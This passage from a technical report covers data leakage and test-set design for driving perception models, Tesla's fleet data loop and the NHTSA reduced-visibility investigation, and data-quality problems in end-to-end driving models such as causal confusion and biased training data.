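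The benchmark scores planned paths from 0 to 100 for staying on the road, avoiding collisions and making progress. Three models that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower after training on the split by place. A fourth, which uses only the car's own speed and past path and so cannot recognise a street, scored 1.5 points lower. For DiffusionDrive, which had the largest drop, the drop was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed in the same direction and 0.7 points elsewhere. The share of scenes in which it scored zero, for example by leaving the road, rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

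Christian Löwens and colleagues had earlier concluded that memory of places was an unlikely explanation for such scores. They removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop for one of the three models. Their benchmark included scenes re-rendered by computer from positions off the recorded path. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with the two other models. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in other cities. The model without sensors also lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so part of the loss has another cause, perhaps local driving patterns. It is still unclear whether memory of places raises scores on re-rendered scenes.

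There is less evidence for object detection, since a parked car may have left by the next drive. On nuScenes, Poh and colleagues also tested SparseDrive, which detects objects, draws a map and plans a path. When the data was split by place, its mapping score fell by 59% and its detection mAP fell from 0.418 to 0.328. The test scenes differed between the splits, so an unknown part of the drop in detection mAP may come from harder scenes.

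Whether testing on places seen in training counts as leakage depends on the ODD. A robotaxi that serves a fixed set of streets can legitimately benefit from training on them, and testing it on recordings of those streets from other days suits its safety claim. Such a test would not suit a car sold for use on every road in a country, because most customers will drive where no recording car has been.

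### How ten practitioners understand leakage

*Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, April 2026) draws on interviews with ten people at one unnamed carmaker. Three of the five researchers work at Volvo Cars. Two of the interviewees design systems, six prepare data or develop models, and two verify the finished functions. Some work on cameras that face the road and others on cameras that watch the driver and passengers.

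Everyone described leakage as contaminated or shared data, but only those who work with data and models explained how it arises. A data scientist counted test images that are very similar to training images as leakage, and a data architect also counted similar subjects in two sets. Similar subjects matter for cabin cameras, because a driver-monitoring network can learn the faces of the people in its training set. The designers and verification engineers thought more about whether the test covered every relevant scenario. One designer did not consider leakage because they saw it as a problem that arises only during implementation.

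A test set needs to cover the relevant driving conditions and stay separate from the training set, and these requirements can conflict. Suppose a company has recorded only one tunnel. If all the tunnel images are in the training set, the test covers no tunnels. If engineers divide the images between the two sets, the test covers tunnels but measures how well the model memorized that one tunnel. An engineer who considers only coverage would divide the images.

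Only the six people who handle data and models had encountered data leakage, either in academic projects or in early trials at work. An ML engineer had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation, and others described similar cases. One person had deliberately leaked data in a pilot study because there was too little data, and the company never released that model. A verification engineer attributed leakage to repeatedly re-splitting the data, which leaves no valid test set.

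Several interviewees noticed the overlap when scores were "too good to be true". One became suspicious when a model did unexpectedly well in scenarios for which the team had little data. Teams also compare image embeddings to find near-copies and use GPS positions to group recordings from the same area. To prevent leakage, the ML engineers split data by simple time and place rules, and they wanted an automatic similarity check whenever new images arrived.

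A suspiciously high score is an unreliable sign of leakage, because modest leakage may turn a poor score into a plausible one. On Cirrus, mAP rose from 0.486 to 0.595 with only 10% of the test images leaked, and an engineer would have little reason to doubt the higher score. The interviewees recalled no case of leakage that reached a released product, but they could report only leakage that somebody had found.

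### What 30,000 images can prove

Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians on streets that are in its training set and 10% on new streets. If 80% of the test set comes from streets in the training set, the measured miss rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. The rate on new streets is almost three times as high.

Repetition within the test set is a separate problem because it makes a result look more certain than it is, even if the training set contains nothing similar. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in each of *n* independent test images. Its true miss rate *p* could still be above zero, since the chance of no misses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

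With 30,000 independent images, the bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose instead that the images come from 300 clips of 100 nearly identical frames each. If the detector finds a pedestrian in one frame of a clip, it will almost certainly find the same pedestrian in the other 99. The test then covers about 300 situations, so the bound is 3/300, or 1 in 100. The company would need 30,000 such clips, each of a different situation, to support the original claim.

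Most real clips lie between these extremes, because pedestrians move and the light changes. The effective sample size is the number of independent images that would carry as much information as the clips do. For clips of *m* frames whose results have a correlation of *r*, it is the total number of frames divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 30,000 frames in clips of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, that is 30,000/10.9, or about 2,750, and the bound becomes roughly 1 in 900. A test with no misses provides no data for estimating the correlation, so the cautious choice is to use the number of clips as the sample size.

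Patel and Jung show how much results can depend on whether frames or whole recordings are counted as independent. They tested whether lidar detectors' share of false detections stayed below a limit when conditions changed, for instance from clear weather to rain. Of their 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted every frame as independent, but only five did when they counted whole recordings. Under their rules, showing that the share is below 1% takes at least 368 independent recordings with no false detections. After setting aside data for choosing the detector's threshold, they had 67 nuScenes recordings left for testing, about ten of them in rain.

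Even those 67 may not be fully independent, because some of the 20-second scenes in nuScenes come from the same longer drive, with the same car, day and weather. Teams that test detectors on consecutive video frames should report the number of drives and places as well as images, or readers cannot tell which bound applies.

### Splits by drive and place

The easiest remedy is to assign each drive entirely to either the training or the test set. This keeps neighbouring frames from appearing in both, and requires only a record of which drive each frame came from. Engineers have to split the data by map area to separate repeated routes as well. Abbaspour and colleagues pass on advice to separate data by place, time and features, but few datasets are large enough to be split in all three ways and still cover every condition.

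Dividing the map requires care because places differ. Lilja and colleagues drew their regions by hand to keep similar proportions of residential, commercial and industrial areas, weather and times of day in each set. In the split by Poh and colleagues, the share of test scenes from Las Vegas rose from 34% to 56%, and the share of training scenes from Singapore, the only city with left-hand traffic, rose from 6% to 9%. The model without sensors scored 2.3 points higher on the new test set than on the old one, although it could not have benefited from familiar streets in either. A company that changes its split therefore cannot compare new scores with old ones until it has retested its earlier models, and it may have to retrain them first.

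Types of places that are rare in the data are the hardest to divide between training and test sets. If a company has recorded two level crossings, a split by place puts all images of each crossing in one set, and the test result for level crossings then depends on a single location. Recording more crossings solves this but costs more than rearranging existing images.

Similarity checks can find overlap that location records miss, for example when a drive's GPS was faulty. Comparing every training image with every test image is manageable for KITTI, which has about 12 million such pairs in the split that Babu and colleagues used. A company with 10 million training images and 100,000 test images has a trillion pairs, so it needs a search index that finds each image's nearest neighbours without comparing every pair. The checks also need a similarity threshold, and a stricter one removes more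 near-copies but also discards more useful images of similar but separate streets.

### Sealed test sets and dataset versions

A sealed test set is one that nobody may train on, tune on or re-split. One interviewed practitioner wanted such a set to come from completely different locations than the training data. Teams also have to limit how often they look at the score. Suppose a team develops 20 versions of a detector, all with a true miss rate of 10%, and tests each on the same 1,000 independent pedestrians. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best will typically show a miss rate of about 8% by luck. Teams should therefore open the sealed set only for a release decision.

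Sealing a test set is expensive because the company pays for labels it never uses for training, often for the rarest and most valuable scenes. The set also becomes outdated as vehicles, road markings and the ODD change, so the company has to keep recording replacements. Sealed labels also contain errors. Correcting them changes the score of an unchanged detector, so the company has to save the old version of the set and retest earlier releases on the new one.

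Dataset versioning means keeping a permanent record of which images, labels and split went into each trained model. Without it, an engineer cannot show that a test image was never used for training. The record must also cover earlier versions of the model, because teams often start training from the previous model's weights. If a team trained version 1 on an image and later moved that image to the test set in a re-split, version 2 may retain what version 1 learned from it, even though the image is not in version 2's training list. The same applies when a team adds outside data or starts from another company's model.

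Versioning takes storage and discipline, and it constrains teams that are used to adding images freely. In their interview study, Babu and colleagues write that companies still need to improve versioning, down to individual image sequences and their metadata. Some practitioners they interviewed wanted each new version to come with a report that flags suspected overlaps. Such a report only helps if someone has the authority to stop a release because of it, and responsibility for leakage at this carmaker was spread over several roles.

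## Tesla's fleet data and its cameras in poor visibility

The cars that recorded the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets covered a few square kilometres of city and drove many streets repeatedly. Tesla instead collects video from cars it has sold, wherever and in whatever weather their owners drive. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone. FSD steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. Since October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating crashes in which glare, fog or dust may have left the cameras unable to see.

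### From a customer's car to a training clip

Customers' cars record far more video than Tesla could upload or label, so software on each car selects the clips worth sending. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described the process at a computer-vision conference in June 2021, when his team had just replaced radar with cameras. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) describes it roughly as follows.

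1. Engineers write a trigger, a rule that marks a moment as interesting. Some triggers fire on disagreement, for instance when a camera and the radar give different results for the same object. Others fire on a kind of scene, such as a tunnel exit or a car with something on its roof.
2. The car saves a short clip from its eight cameras and uploads it.
3. Large neural networks on Tesla's servers label the clip, and people correct the labels.
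4. Engineers add the clip to the dataset and retrain the network that runs in the car.
5. Customers' cars run the new network in shadow mode, in which it processes live video but controls nothing. Software compares its output with the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. Disagreements set off triggers, and the loop starts again.

A Tesla patent application published in 2020 describes a trigger, a small classifier, that helps determine whether the car sends a recording. The classifier scores the moment using the intermediate output of the network already running in the car, so it needs little extra computing. According to Dynamically Typed, a newsletter on AI, engineers also turned wrong predictions into tests for later versions.

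Shadow mode lets Tesla test a network on real roads without its decisions putting anyone at risk. But the live video is unlabelled, so a disagreement between sources shows only that at least one of them is wrong. If the old and new networks miss the same pedestrian, they agree, and comparing them does not reveal the error. A detector-based search overlooks some label errors for the same reason. Shadow mode also cannot show what would have happened if the new network had been driving. If it would have braked too late, the human driver has usually braked already, so the dangerous situation does not occur.

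Tesla gave two sets of figures for the dataset it built to replace radar, the second at a presentation called AI Day.

| | June 2021 | August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers or conditions | 221 triggers | about 200 conditions |
| Clips | 1 million, of 10 seconds each | 2.5 million |
| Labels | 6 billion objects | over 10 billion |
| Rounds of shadow mode | 7 | not given |

Both columns describe the same project, so either the dataset had grown or Tesla was counting differently. Six billion objects in a million ten-second clips is 6,000 per clip, which must include the same cars counted in many frames. The number of clips is therefore a better guide to variety, although many clips may show similar scenes.

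Tesla also used about 300 million simulated images with almost half a billion labels. Simulation can produce scenes that are too rare to wait for on real roads, such as people running along a motorway with a dog, and its labels are exact because the software places every object.

Tesla used to buy labels from another company. Karpathy said at AI Day that this was slow and the quality "not amazing", and that Tesla had since built its own labelling staff of more than 1,000 people, who worked alongside the engineers. Labelling in-house removes some of the hand-offs that cause errors in the European supply chain.

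### Labelling with hindsight

A network in the car has to estimate another vehicle's speed from frames it has already received. Suppose the car in front brakes at a steady 6 metres per second squared. Its average speed over the past second equals its speed half a second ago, which is 3 metres per second higher than its current speed. Software on a server can remove this error by averaging over the half second before and the half second after each moment.

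Later frames also help when something hides an object. Suppose the car in front is 40 metres away when a truck's spray hides it, and 30 metres away when it reappears two seconds later. If that car braked steadily throughout, the software can label the gap one second into the spray as 37.5 metres. An onboard network that kept the last measured gap would still output 40 metres.

Tesla's labelling software uses the same principle for the road itself. A small network takes a position on the ground and returns its height and type, such as lane line or kerb. The software projects these points into all the camera images and compares them with what other networks detected there. It then adjusts the small network until the two agree across every camera and frame. In one example at AI Day, Tesla combined 16 trips through the same place, so that each trip filled in parts of the road that the others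 had captured poorly.

In December 2021 Karpathy showed outputs from networks that assign every pixel to an object or surface. Electrek (2021) quotes him as saying the outputs were "too raw to run in the car" but fed the auto-labellers.

In Tesla's most relevant example, early versions of the camera-only network lost track of the vehicle in front when a truck ahead shed snow across the camera's view. Engineers asked the fleet for similar clips, and the auto-labellers processed 10,000 of them within a week, a job Tesla said would have taken people several months. After retraining, the network kept track of the hidden vehicle in the videos Tesla showed. The example shows that the loop can fix a weakness engineers have noticed. Tesla did not say how often the network lost vehicles before and after retraining, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

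Tesla has not published a comparison between its automatic labels and careful human ones. Waymo has done so for labels made from lidar. In 2021, Charles Qi and colleagues at Waymo reported on software that combines the views of each object across a whole recording. They had people relabel the vehicles in five recordings, then scored both the new human labels and the automatic ones against the dataset's published labels. When a three-dimensional box had to overlap the published one with an IoU of at least 0.7, the average precision was about 0.86 for people and 0.85 for the software. At an IoU of 0.8, the figures were 0.60 and 0.57.

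The software matched the published labels nearly as well as the human labelers did, and they often disagreed with those labels about the exact position of a box. The test covered only vehicles and used few recordings. Lidar also measures distance directly, while software that labels from cameras has to infer it, so Waymo's result does not establish how accurate Tesla's labels are.

### Triggers and glare

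After the 2021 talk, someone asked Karpathy whether software could come up with the triggers. He thought that general triggers would not represent the actual errors well, and that a trigger for tunnels was something "you as a person have to intuit". The fleet therefore sends data on situations that engineers thought to look for and on any that produce a disagreement.

Low sun may blind the forward cameras at the same moment, and the old and new networks then receive the same washed-out image. Comparing the cameras with each other, or the old network with the new one, can therefore fail to reveal an error. Radar could have provided a separate check, but Tesla had begun selling cars without it, and Karpathy said that its noise was now holding the system back. The driver can still reveal an error by braking for something the network did not report, unless the sun has blinded the driver too.

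If a person becomes visible only at 10 metres, the software can still work out where she was standing and put a box around her in the earlier frames. If she never becomes visible, the clip has no label for her and training treats that part of the road as empty. Even a correct box may not help much in a blinded frame, because the pixels contain no trace of her. The network could learn that people sometimes stand in glare, but not where this one is.

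Rare scenes are also hard to isolate because false triggers can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a fleet drives 30 million kilometres a day and engineers want clips of a scene that occurs once every 10 million kilometres. The fleet would encounter it about three times a day. If the trigger also fires by mistake once every 10,000 kilometres, the cars would upload 3,000 unwanted clips along with the three useful ones, and people or software would have to sort them.

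The size of the fleet is thus a poor measure of what the training data contains. Tesla has written on X that its cars cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". The mileage gives Tesla a chance to record rare scenes, but to support the safety claim, Tesla would also have to show that its triggers caught those scenes, that the labels were right and that the retrained system handled those scenes.

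### From labelled objects to recorded driving

Tesla later replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with an end-to-end model trained on millions of video clips, in version 12 of FSD, which reached customers widely in early 2024. Such a model can learn from the path the driver took, which the car already records, so nobody has to draw boxes around objects before a clip can be used for training.

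Tesla's effort has shifted from labelling data to selecting it. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, wrote in October 2025 that the fleet could supply the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day, far more than Tesla could take in, so the company still has to filter for interesting clips. He also wrote that the model could output objects and road boundaries for engineers to inspect. Tesla has not published new counts of triggers, clips or labels that compare directly with those from 2021.

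When glare blinds the camera, the clip still includes the path the driver took. If the driver braked for someone the camera did not capture, a model trained to follow that path gets an example of braking for no visible reason. Too many examples like that could teach it to brake at random, but leaving them out removes some of the scenes in which a camera-only car most needs to slow down.

### Nine crashes in reduced visibility

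NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that happen while a driver-assistance system is on. Four such reports led it to open a preliminary evaluation of FSD on 17 October 2024. ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* reported that the agency would look for similar crashes and ask whether Tesla's updates had changed how the system performs in low visibility.

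NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed this first stage on 18 March 2026, raised the count to nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. The same day, the agency opened an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The estimated number of vehicles rose from 2.41 million to 3.2 million. These are FSD-equipped Model S and X cars from model year 2016, Model 3 from 2017, Model Y from 2020 and Cybertruck from 2023, all through model year 2026. Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, according to Transport Topics.

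The fatal crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona, on 28 November 2023. A Tesla with FSD engaged hit a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her vehicle after a rear-end collision. CBT News reports that the Tesla's driver was struggling with sun glare and has not faced charges. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024.

The investigation centres on what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. Tesla introduced it when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, with missing or late warnings. In each of these, FSD had also lost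 track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late warning is of little use at high speed. If a driver at 100 km/h needs 2.5 seconds to understand an alert and start braking, and the car then slows at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels 69 metres before the brakes act and another 55 metres before it stops. The alert therefore has to come at least 124 metres, or about four and a half seconds, before the obstacle. In bright glare, the alert may be the driver's only sign that the cameras are failing, because the driver may still see the road well.

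### Tesla's updates and its answers to the agency

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona crash. The crash may have prompted the update, but the timing alone does not prove it. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA opened its engineering analysis, it wrote that both the original and updated systems raised concern, and that it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or to which cars. It also listed six more recent incidents for study.

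On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the loss of performance that glare causes. The term seems to mean feeding the network the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. A 12-bit reading distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness, while an ordinary 8-bit image distinguishes only 256, so a network with raw readings may find a person in an area that would look plain white in the processed picture. Raw readings don't help where the light saturates the sensor itself, or where fog scatters the light before it reaches the lens. In July 2026, NHTSA asked for Tesla's tests of the feature and a list of the hardware and software versions that have it.

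NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 questions about sensors, software, warnings and data. One concerns a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA asked for the emails, test records and technical reports behind the document. It also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare.

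NHTSA also asked whether some of Tesla's public statements were accurate. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had written that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post that described trouble in fog, rain and direct sun. Tesla had written that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". In a footnote on its website, Tesla says that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. If the system is meant for all conditions, fog and glare are within its ODD, and Tesla's safety evidence has to cover them.

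### The training data behind the warning

Deciding whether a camera can see well enough is a classification task that depends on labelled examples. In Question 15, NHTSA asked for the number of images in the training, validation and test sets for two versions of the warning software, and how many of them show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked for each version's correct detections, false alarms and misses, the threshold at which it triggers, and ten randomly chosen training examples of every condition that triggers it.

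With these numbers, the agency could tell whether Tesla had enough examples of poor visibility to measure the system's failures. If the system missed nothing in 300 independent glare scenes, the rule of three means its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. With 30 scenes, it could be as high as about 10%. The agency would also need to know how many separate drives the images came from, because images from the same drive may not be independent.

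The threshold involves a difficult trade-off, because dangerous visibility is rare. Suppose it occurs in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving.

| Setting | Dangerous minutes with an alert | Dangerous minutes without one | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| Strict | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |

Drivers are likely to ignore alerts that are nearly always false, so a maker has reason to prefer the strict setting, but that setting leaves six times as many dangerous minutes without a warning. NHTSA asked Tesla to list any changes since April 2023 that reduced false braking and slowdowns in poor visibility, and to say whether they led to more misses. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and what Tesla had done to test the effect on drivers.

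No public finding attributes the nine crashes to the training data, the cameras or the software. NHTSA has so far described an alleged defect in the system that detects poor visibility and warns the driver. It has noted that FSD uses only cameras, but it has not concluded that radar would have prevented any of the crashes. The "data and labeling limitations" at Tesla that NHTSA mentions concern the company's crash records, not its training images. Those limitations prevented Tesla from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and the agency believes that some may have gone unreported.

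Severe crashes can also be missing from the fleet's data. In a June 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Markey, US senators pointed out that Tesla receives no data automatically when a crash destroys the car's communication system. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that damage and poor mobile coverage can affect what data it captures. Some of the most instructive clips could therefore be missing from the training data unless someone recovers them from the wreck.

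Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles are not enough to calculate a crash rate, because many owners rarely or never use FSD and some crashes may be missing. NHTSA has therefore asked for the miles driven each month with FSD, with Tesla's other assistance features and by hand. To calculate a rate for poor visibility, it would also need the miles driven in fog, glare and dust, which Tesla could estimate only if its software recognised those conditions. In its letter, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it, so a crash still counts if the system switches off just before impact.

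Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon-counting and the individual crashes. The question about datasets kept its August deadline, but no figures from Tesla's answer have become public. By early December 2026 there was no report of a recall over reduced visibility or of an end to the investigation.

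Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, wrote in November about three more deadly US crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on. Because the federal crash records are redacted, outsiders cannot easily tell what role the system played.

### Who could watch customers' recordings

Employees who label clips or check automatic labels have to look at what customers' cameras recorded. In April 2023 Reuters reported that groups of Tesla employees had shared some of these recordings on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. The report was based on interviews with nine former employees, who described videos of crashes and road rage, and one of a naked man approaching a car. Reuters did not obtain the recordings and could not determine whether the sharing had continued.

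Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. Its privacy notice told customers that camera recordings stayed anonymous and were not linked to them or their cars. Seven of the former employees said the program they used could show where a recording was made, which might reveal where an owner lived. A Tesla owner in California filed a proposed class action the day after the report. The complaint drew on Reuters' account, so it is not independent evidence of what the employees did.

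Blurring faces before labelling would have protected some of the people in the videos and, judging by experiments on public datasets, would have made pedestrian detection only slightly less accurate. Location data is harder to remove because engineers use it to combine several trips through the same junction and to keep images of the same street from appearing in both the training and test sets. A company can reduce the privacy risk by giving labellers only the images and keeping the coordinates in a separate system with fewer users.

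## Practitioners on data for end-to-end driving models

An end-to-end model learns from the path a driver took, so it needs fewer hand-drawn labels than an object detector. Engineers who work with such models describe different data problems. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine worked on cars or other safety-critical AI, and the rest worked in telecoms, industrial automation, data services and general AI development.

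Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Gopinath coded all the transcripts, and nobody else coded them independently. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and companies in an industry partnership called Software Center paid part of the cost. The study shows which problems experienced engineers run into but not how common they are, and some of its most striking points come from one person. Other groups have measured several of the same problems in experiments.

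### When the label is somebody's driving

An object detector learns from labels that each give a box and a class, but the label for an end-to-end model is usually the path the car followed over the next few seconds. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset that gives the car's position four times a second for five seconds, so each label is a list of 20 points. During training, the network receives the camera images up to a given moment and predicts the points that followed, which is called imitation learning. The path comes from the car's own log, so it accurately records where the car went.

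Accurately recorded driving is still a bad label if the driving itself was bad. If drivers often roll through a stop sign, the network learns to roll through it. One automotive participant told Gopinath and colleagues that teams have to judge whether the recorded driving was good behaviour to learn from. Several paths may also be equally good. If half the drivers pass a crate in the road on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest average squared distance from theirs hits the crate.

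Waymo paid trained raters to judge driving in 4,021 rare scenes, such as a flock of birds or a falling scooter. For each scene, a model proposed up to 64 paths, software narrowed these down, usually to fewer than 12, and raters chose three to score. A path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. They may deduct more when several faults coincide. If the rules are read literally, a path with one collision and no other fault scores 8, which is above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe path.

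A model scores well if its path stays close to a highly rated one. At normal speeds, it can be up to 1 metre to the side after three seconds without penalty. Beyond that, the score drops quickly. A model 1.2 metres from a path rated 10 scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. Across 19 models that other teams submitted, this score was only mildly related to the usual measure, the average distance from the path the car actually took. One model was among the best by distance but scored worse than most on the rating-based measure. The distance measure evidently misses much of what people consider good driving.

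At this scale, people review only a tiny part of the data. Waymo's software searched 6.4 million miles of recordings for rare scenes, and about 0.03% remained after people checked the results. The search relied on automatic labels, so it could easily skip a scene if the labelling software had missed the unusual object.

### From a wrong action back to the data

Suppose a car brakes late for a cyclist. In a modular system, an engineer can check whether the car detected the cyclist. If it didn't, the engineer looks at the detector and its training images. If it did, the engineer looks at the planner. An end-to-end model may not produce a list of detected objects to check. One participant in Gopinath and colleagues' study called this a "pixel to torque" problem, because the cause could lie in the camera image, the training data or the network itself. Another described the models as "just a bunch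 of tensors" (arrays of numbers) and said that diagnosis depends on experiments.

To find out whether one source of data caused the late braking, engineers can retrain the network without it and compare the two versions, but retraining is slow. Even a research model in the CARLA driving simulator took two to three days to train on four processors. At that rate, testing 20 suspect sources one at a time would take 40 to 60 days, and would miss a fault that two sources cause together. Participants also reported that separate teams own the data sources, the models and the checks, and that nobody owns the chain that connects them.

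A network can also predict the driver's actions correctly for the wrong reason, which researchers call causal confusion. The standard example, from Pim de Haan and colleagues in 2019, is a light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the light is visible in the training images, a network can learn to brake when it is on. This works well on recordings, but when the network drives the car, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network gets no cue to start braking.

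In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tested this in CARLA by drawing icons on each image that showed the previous action, including a red circle for braking. They measured the driving score, the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. On routes used in training, their method, designed to counter causal confusion, scored 62.4 without the icons and 44.7 with them. Plain imitation did worse in both cases. In a separate test, a robot arm trained by plain imitation lifted a carrot in five of ten attempts, but in only one of ten with irrelevant objects in the background. Their method succeeded seven times in each setting. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, but the drop for plain imitation is large.

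The method uses a vision-language model to pick out the objects that matter, then trains the driving network to respond less to the rest of the image. This can introduce new errors. Gong and colleagues judge importance from the first frame of each stretch of video, and they warn that this may miss a pedestrian who then enters a crossing. They also give a pedestrian on the pavement as an example of an object that should not affect driving, though a careful driver might watch that person in case they step out.

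An audit can also look for causal confusion in a finished model. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the driving model SparseDrive by removing one detected object at a time from the planner's input and measuring how far the planned path moved. On average, objects that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence as objects that could not. In some frames, however, an irrelevant object moved the path as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the standard test scores by less than 0.1 metres. Those scores are open-loop, meaning they compare the planned path with a recording and the model never drives, so they barely reflect whether the model relied on the relevant objects.

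### Good drivers who make poor teachers

Recorded driving can be safe and still be poor training data. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024), Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues trained a model called TransFuser++ to imitate a rule-based program that drives in the CARLA simulator. The program has access to the simulator's data, so it slowed down for pedestrians who were still hidden behind parked cars. They adjusted it to brake later and more sharply, stopping about 4 metres from a pedestrian in plain view. The program's own rate of pedestrian collisions stayed the same, but models trained on the adjusted driving hit about a quarter as many pedestrians as models trained on the original driving.

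The likely reason is that the cautious program braked for something the camera could not see, so the images gave the network no consistent cue for braking. The same problem arises when a Tesla driver brakes for a person whom glare hides from the camera. Even with the adjustment, in one night scene the trained model hit a pedestrian who became visible only when the headlights reached them.

How engineers weight the examples also matters. Developers often give rare classes more weight so that common ones do not dominate training. In this dataset, a target speed of zero was the most common class, so it received the lowest weight, 0.29, compared with 4.76 for 16 metres per second. An error on a braking frame counted about one sixteenth as much as an error on a frame with a target speed of 16 metres per second. The stationary frames included long waits at red lights, which are of little use for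 training, but also stops for pedestrians. Removing the weights raised the average driving score from 82 to 85.

Dropping frames in which the driving barely changed was a better way to remove the repetition. Zimmerlin and colleagues kept every frame in which the target speed or the direction of the path changed noticeably, plus 14% of the others. This halved the dataset, and the model scored 5.6 on a harder set of secret routes, compared with 5.2 when trained on the full data. They made twice as many training passes over the smaller dataset, so the total computation was about the same.

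*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023), an earlier study from the same group, found two biases in almost all the leading CARLA models. The models got back on course largely by steering towards the next navigation point, and they slowed down partly because they averaged several possible future positions. Both behaviours can look like sensible driving in a test without depending on an understanding of the road ahead.

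### Models that check their own training data

One automotive engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that automatic checks miss lane markings drawn in the wrong place in lidar data. The engineer's team therefore trains a first model, runs it over all the data, and sends sequences with unusually high loss back for correction. This is a form of loss inspection, and it finds errors in datasets too large to review by hand.

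The method is circular because the model learned from the labels it is checking. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sequences, 30 contain random slips and 20 contain the same mistake because one annotation team measured lane markings from the wrong edge. The model probably learns the shared mistake, so those 20 sequences have a low loss. If the check finds 24 of the 30 slips and none of the shared mistakes, the team running it corrects 24 sequences and believes the data is nearly clean, although 26 errors remain.

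The check can also make the data worse. If most annotators measure from the wrong edge and a few do it correctly, the correct labels have the highest loss, and reviewers who trust the model may change them to match the rest. To avoid this, a team needs a sample that people label independently, without seeing the model's output. Participants wanted such human checks to remain, and one warned that a team cannot automate everything.

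A label may describe something a camera observed or, in synthetic data, something a model generated. A participant who works on decentralised AI pointed out that synthetic examples made from a few real ones stay close to them. If engineers generate 3,000 synthetic recordings from three real ones of wheelchair users at night, the dataset is still based on only three real encounters. An automotive participant doubted whether scenes rendered by a neural network capture real conditions.

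Generated data is sometimes better than recorded data, however. A telecoms participant trusted synthetic depth data more than outdoor measurements, because every distance in a simulator is known exactly. An automotive participant used artificial scenarios for events too rare to record. It would be sensible to accept more generated data for training than for validation, since a made-up test scene tests only conditions its makers imagined. One automotive participant likewise described separate acceptance thresholds for training and validation.

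### Choosing 1,400 clips out of 9,924

Few companies publish how they select driving data, but competition teams sometimes do. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a team's entry to a challenge in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that rebuilds real drives as scenes a model can drive through. The team, from the Korean university KAIST, started with about 2,000 clips and wanted to fill the gaps from a collection of about 300,000. They first kept only clips from suitable countries and vehicle types, so that traffic rules and camera positions matched, and further selection reduced the pool to 9,924. They then used three methods to pick clips from that pool over four rounds.

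1. The team sorted clips by how the car accelerated, how it turned, and whether vehicles, pedestrians or other objects were nearby. This gave 6 × 5 × 8 = 240 categories. They added clips in the categories where the starting data was thin, and after the first training run, clips that resembled the model's failures.
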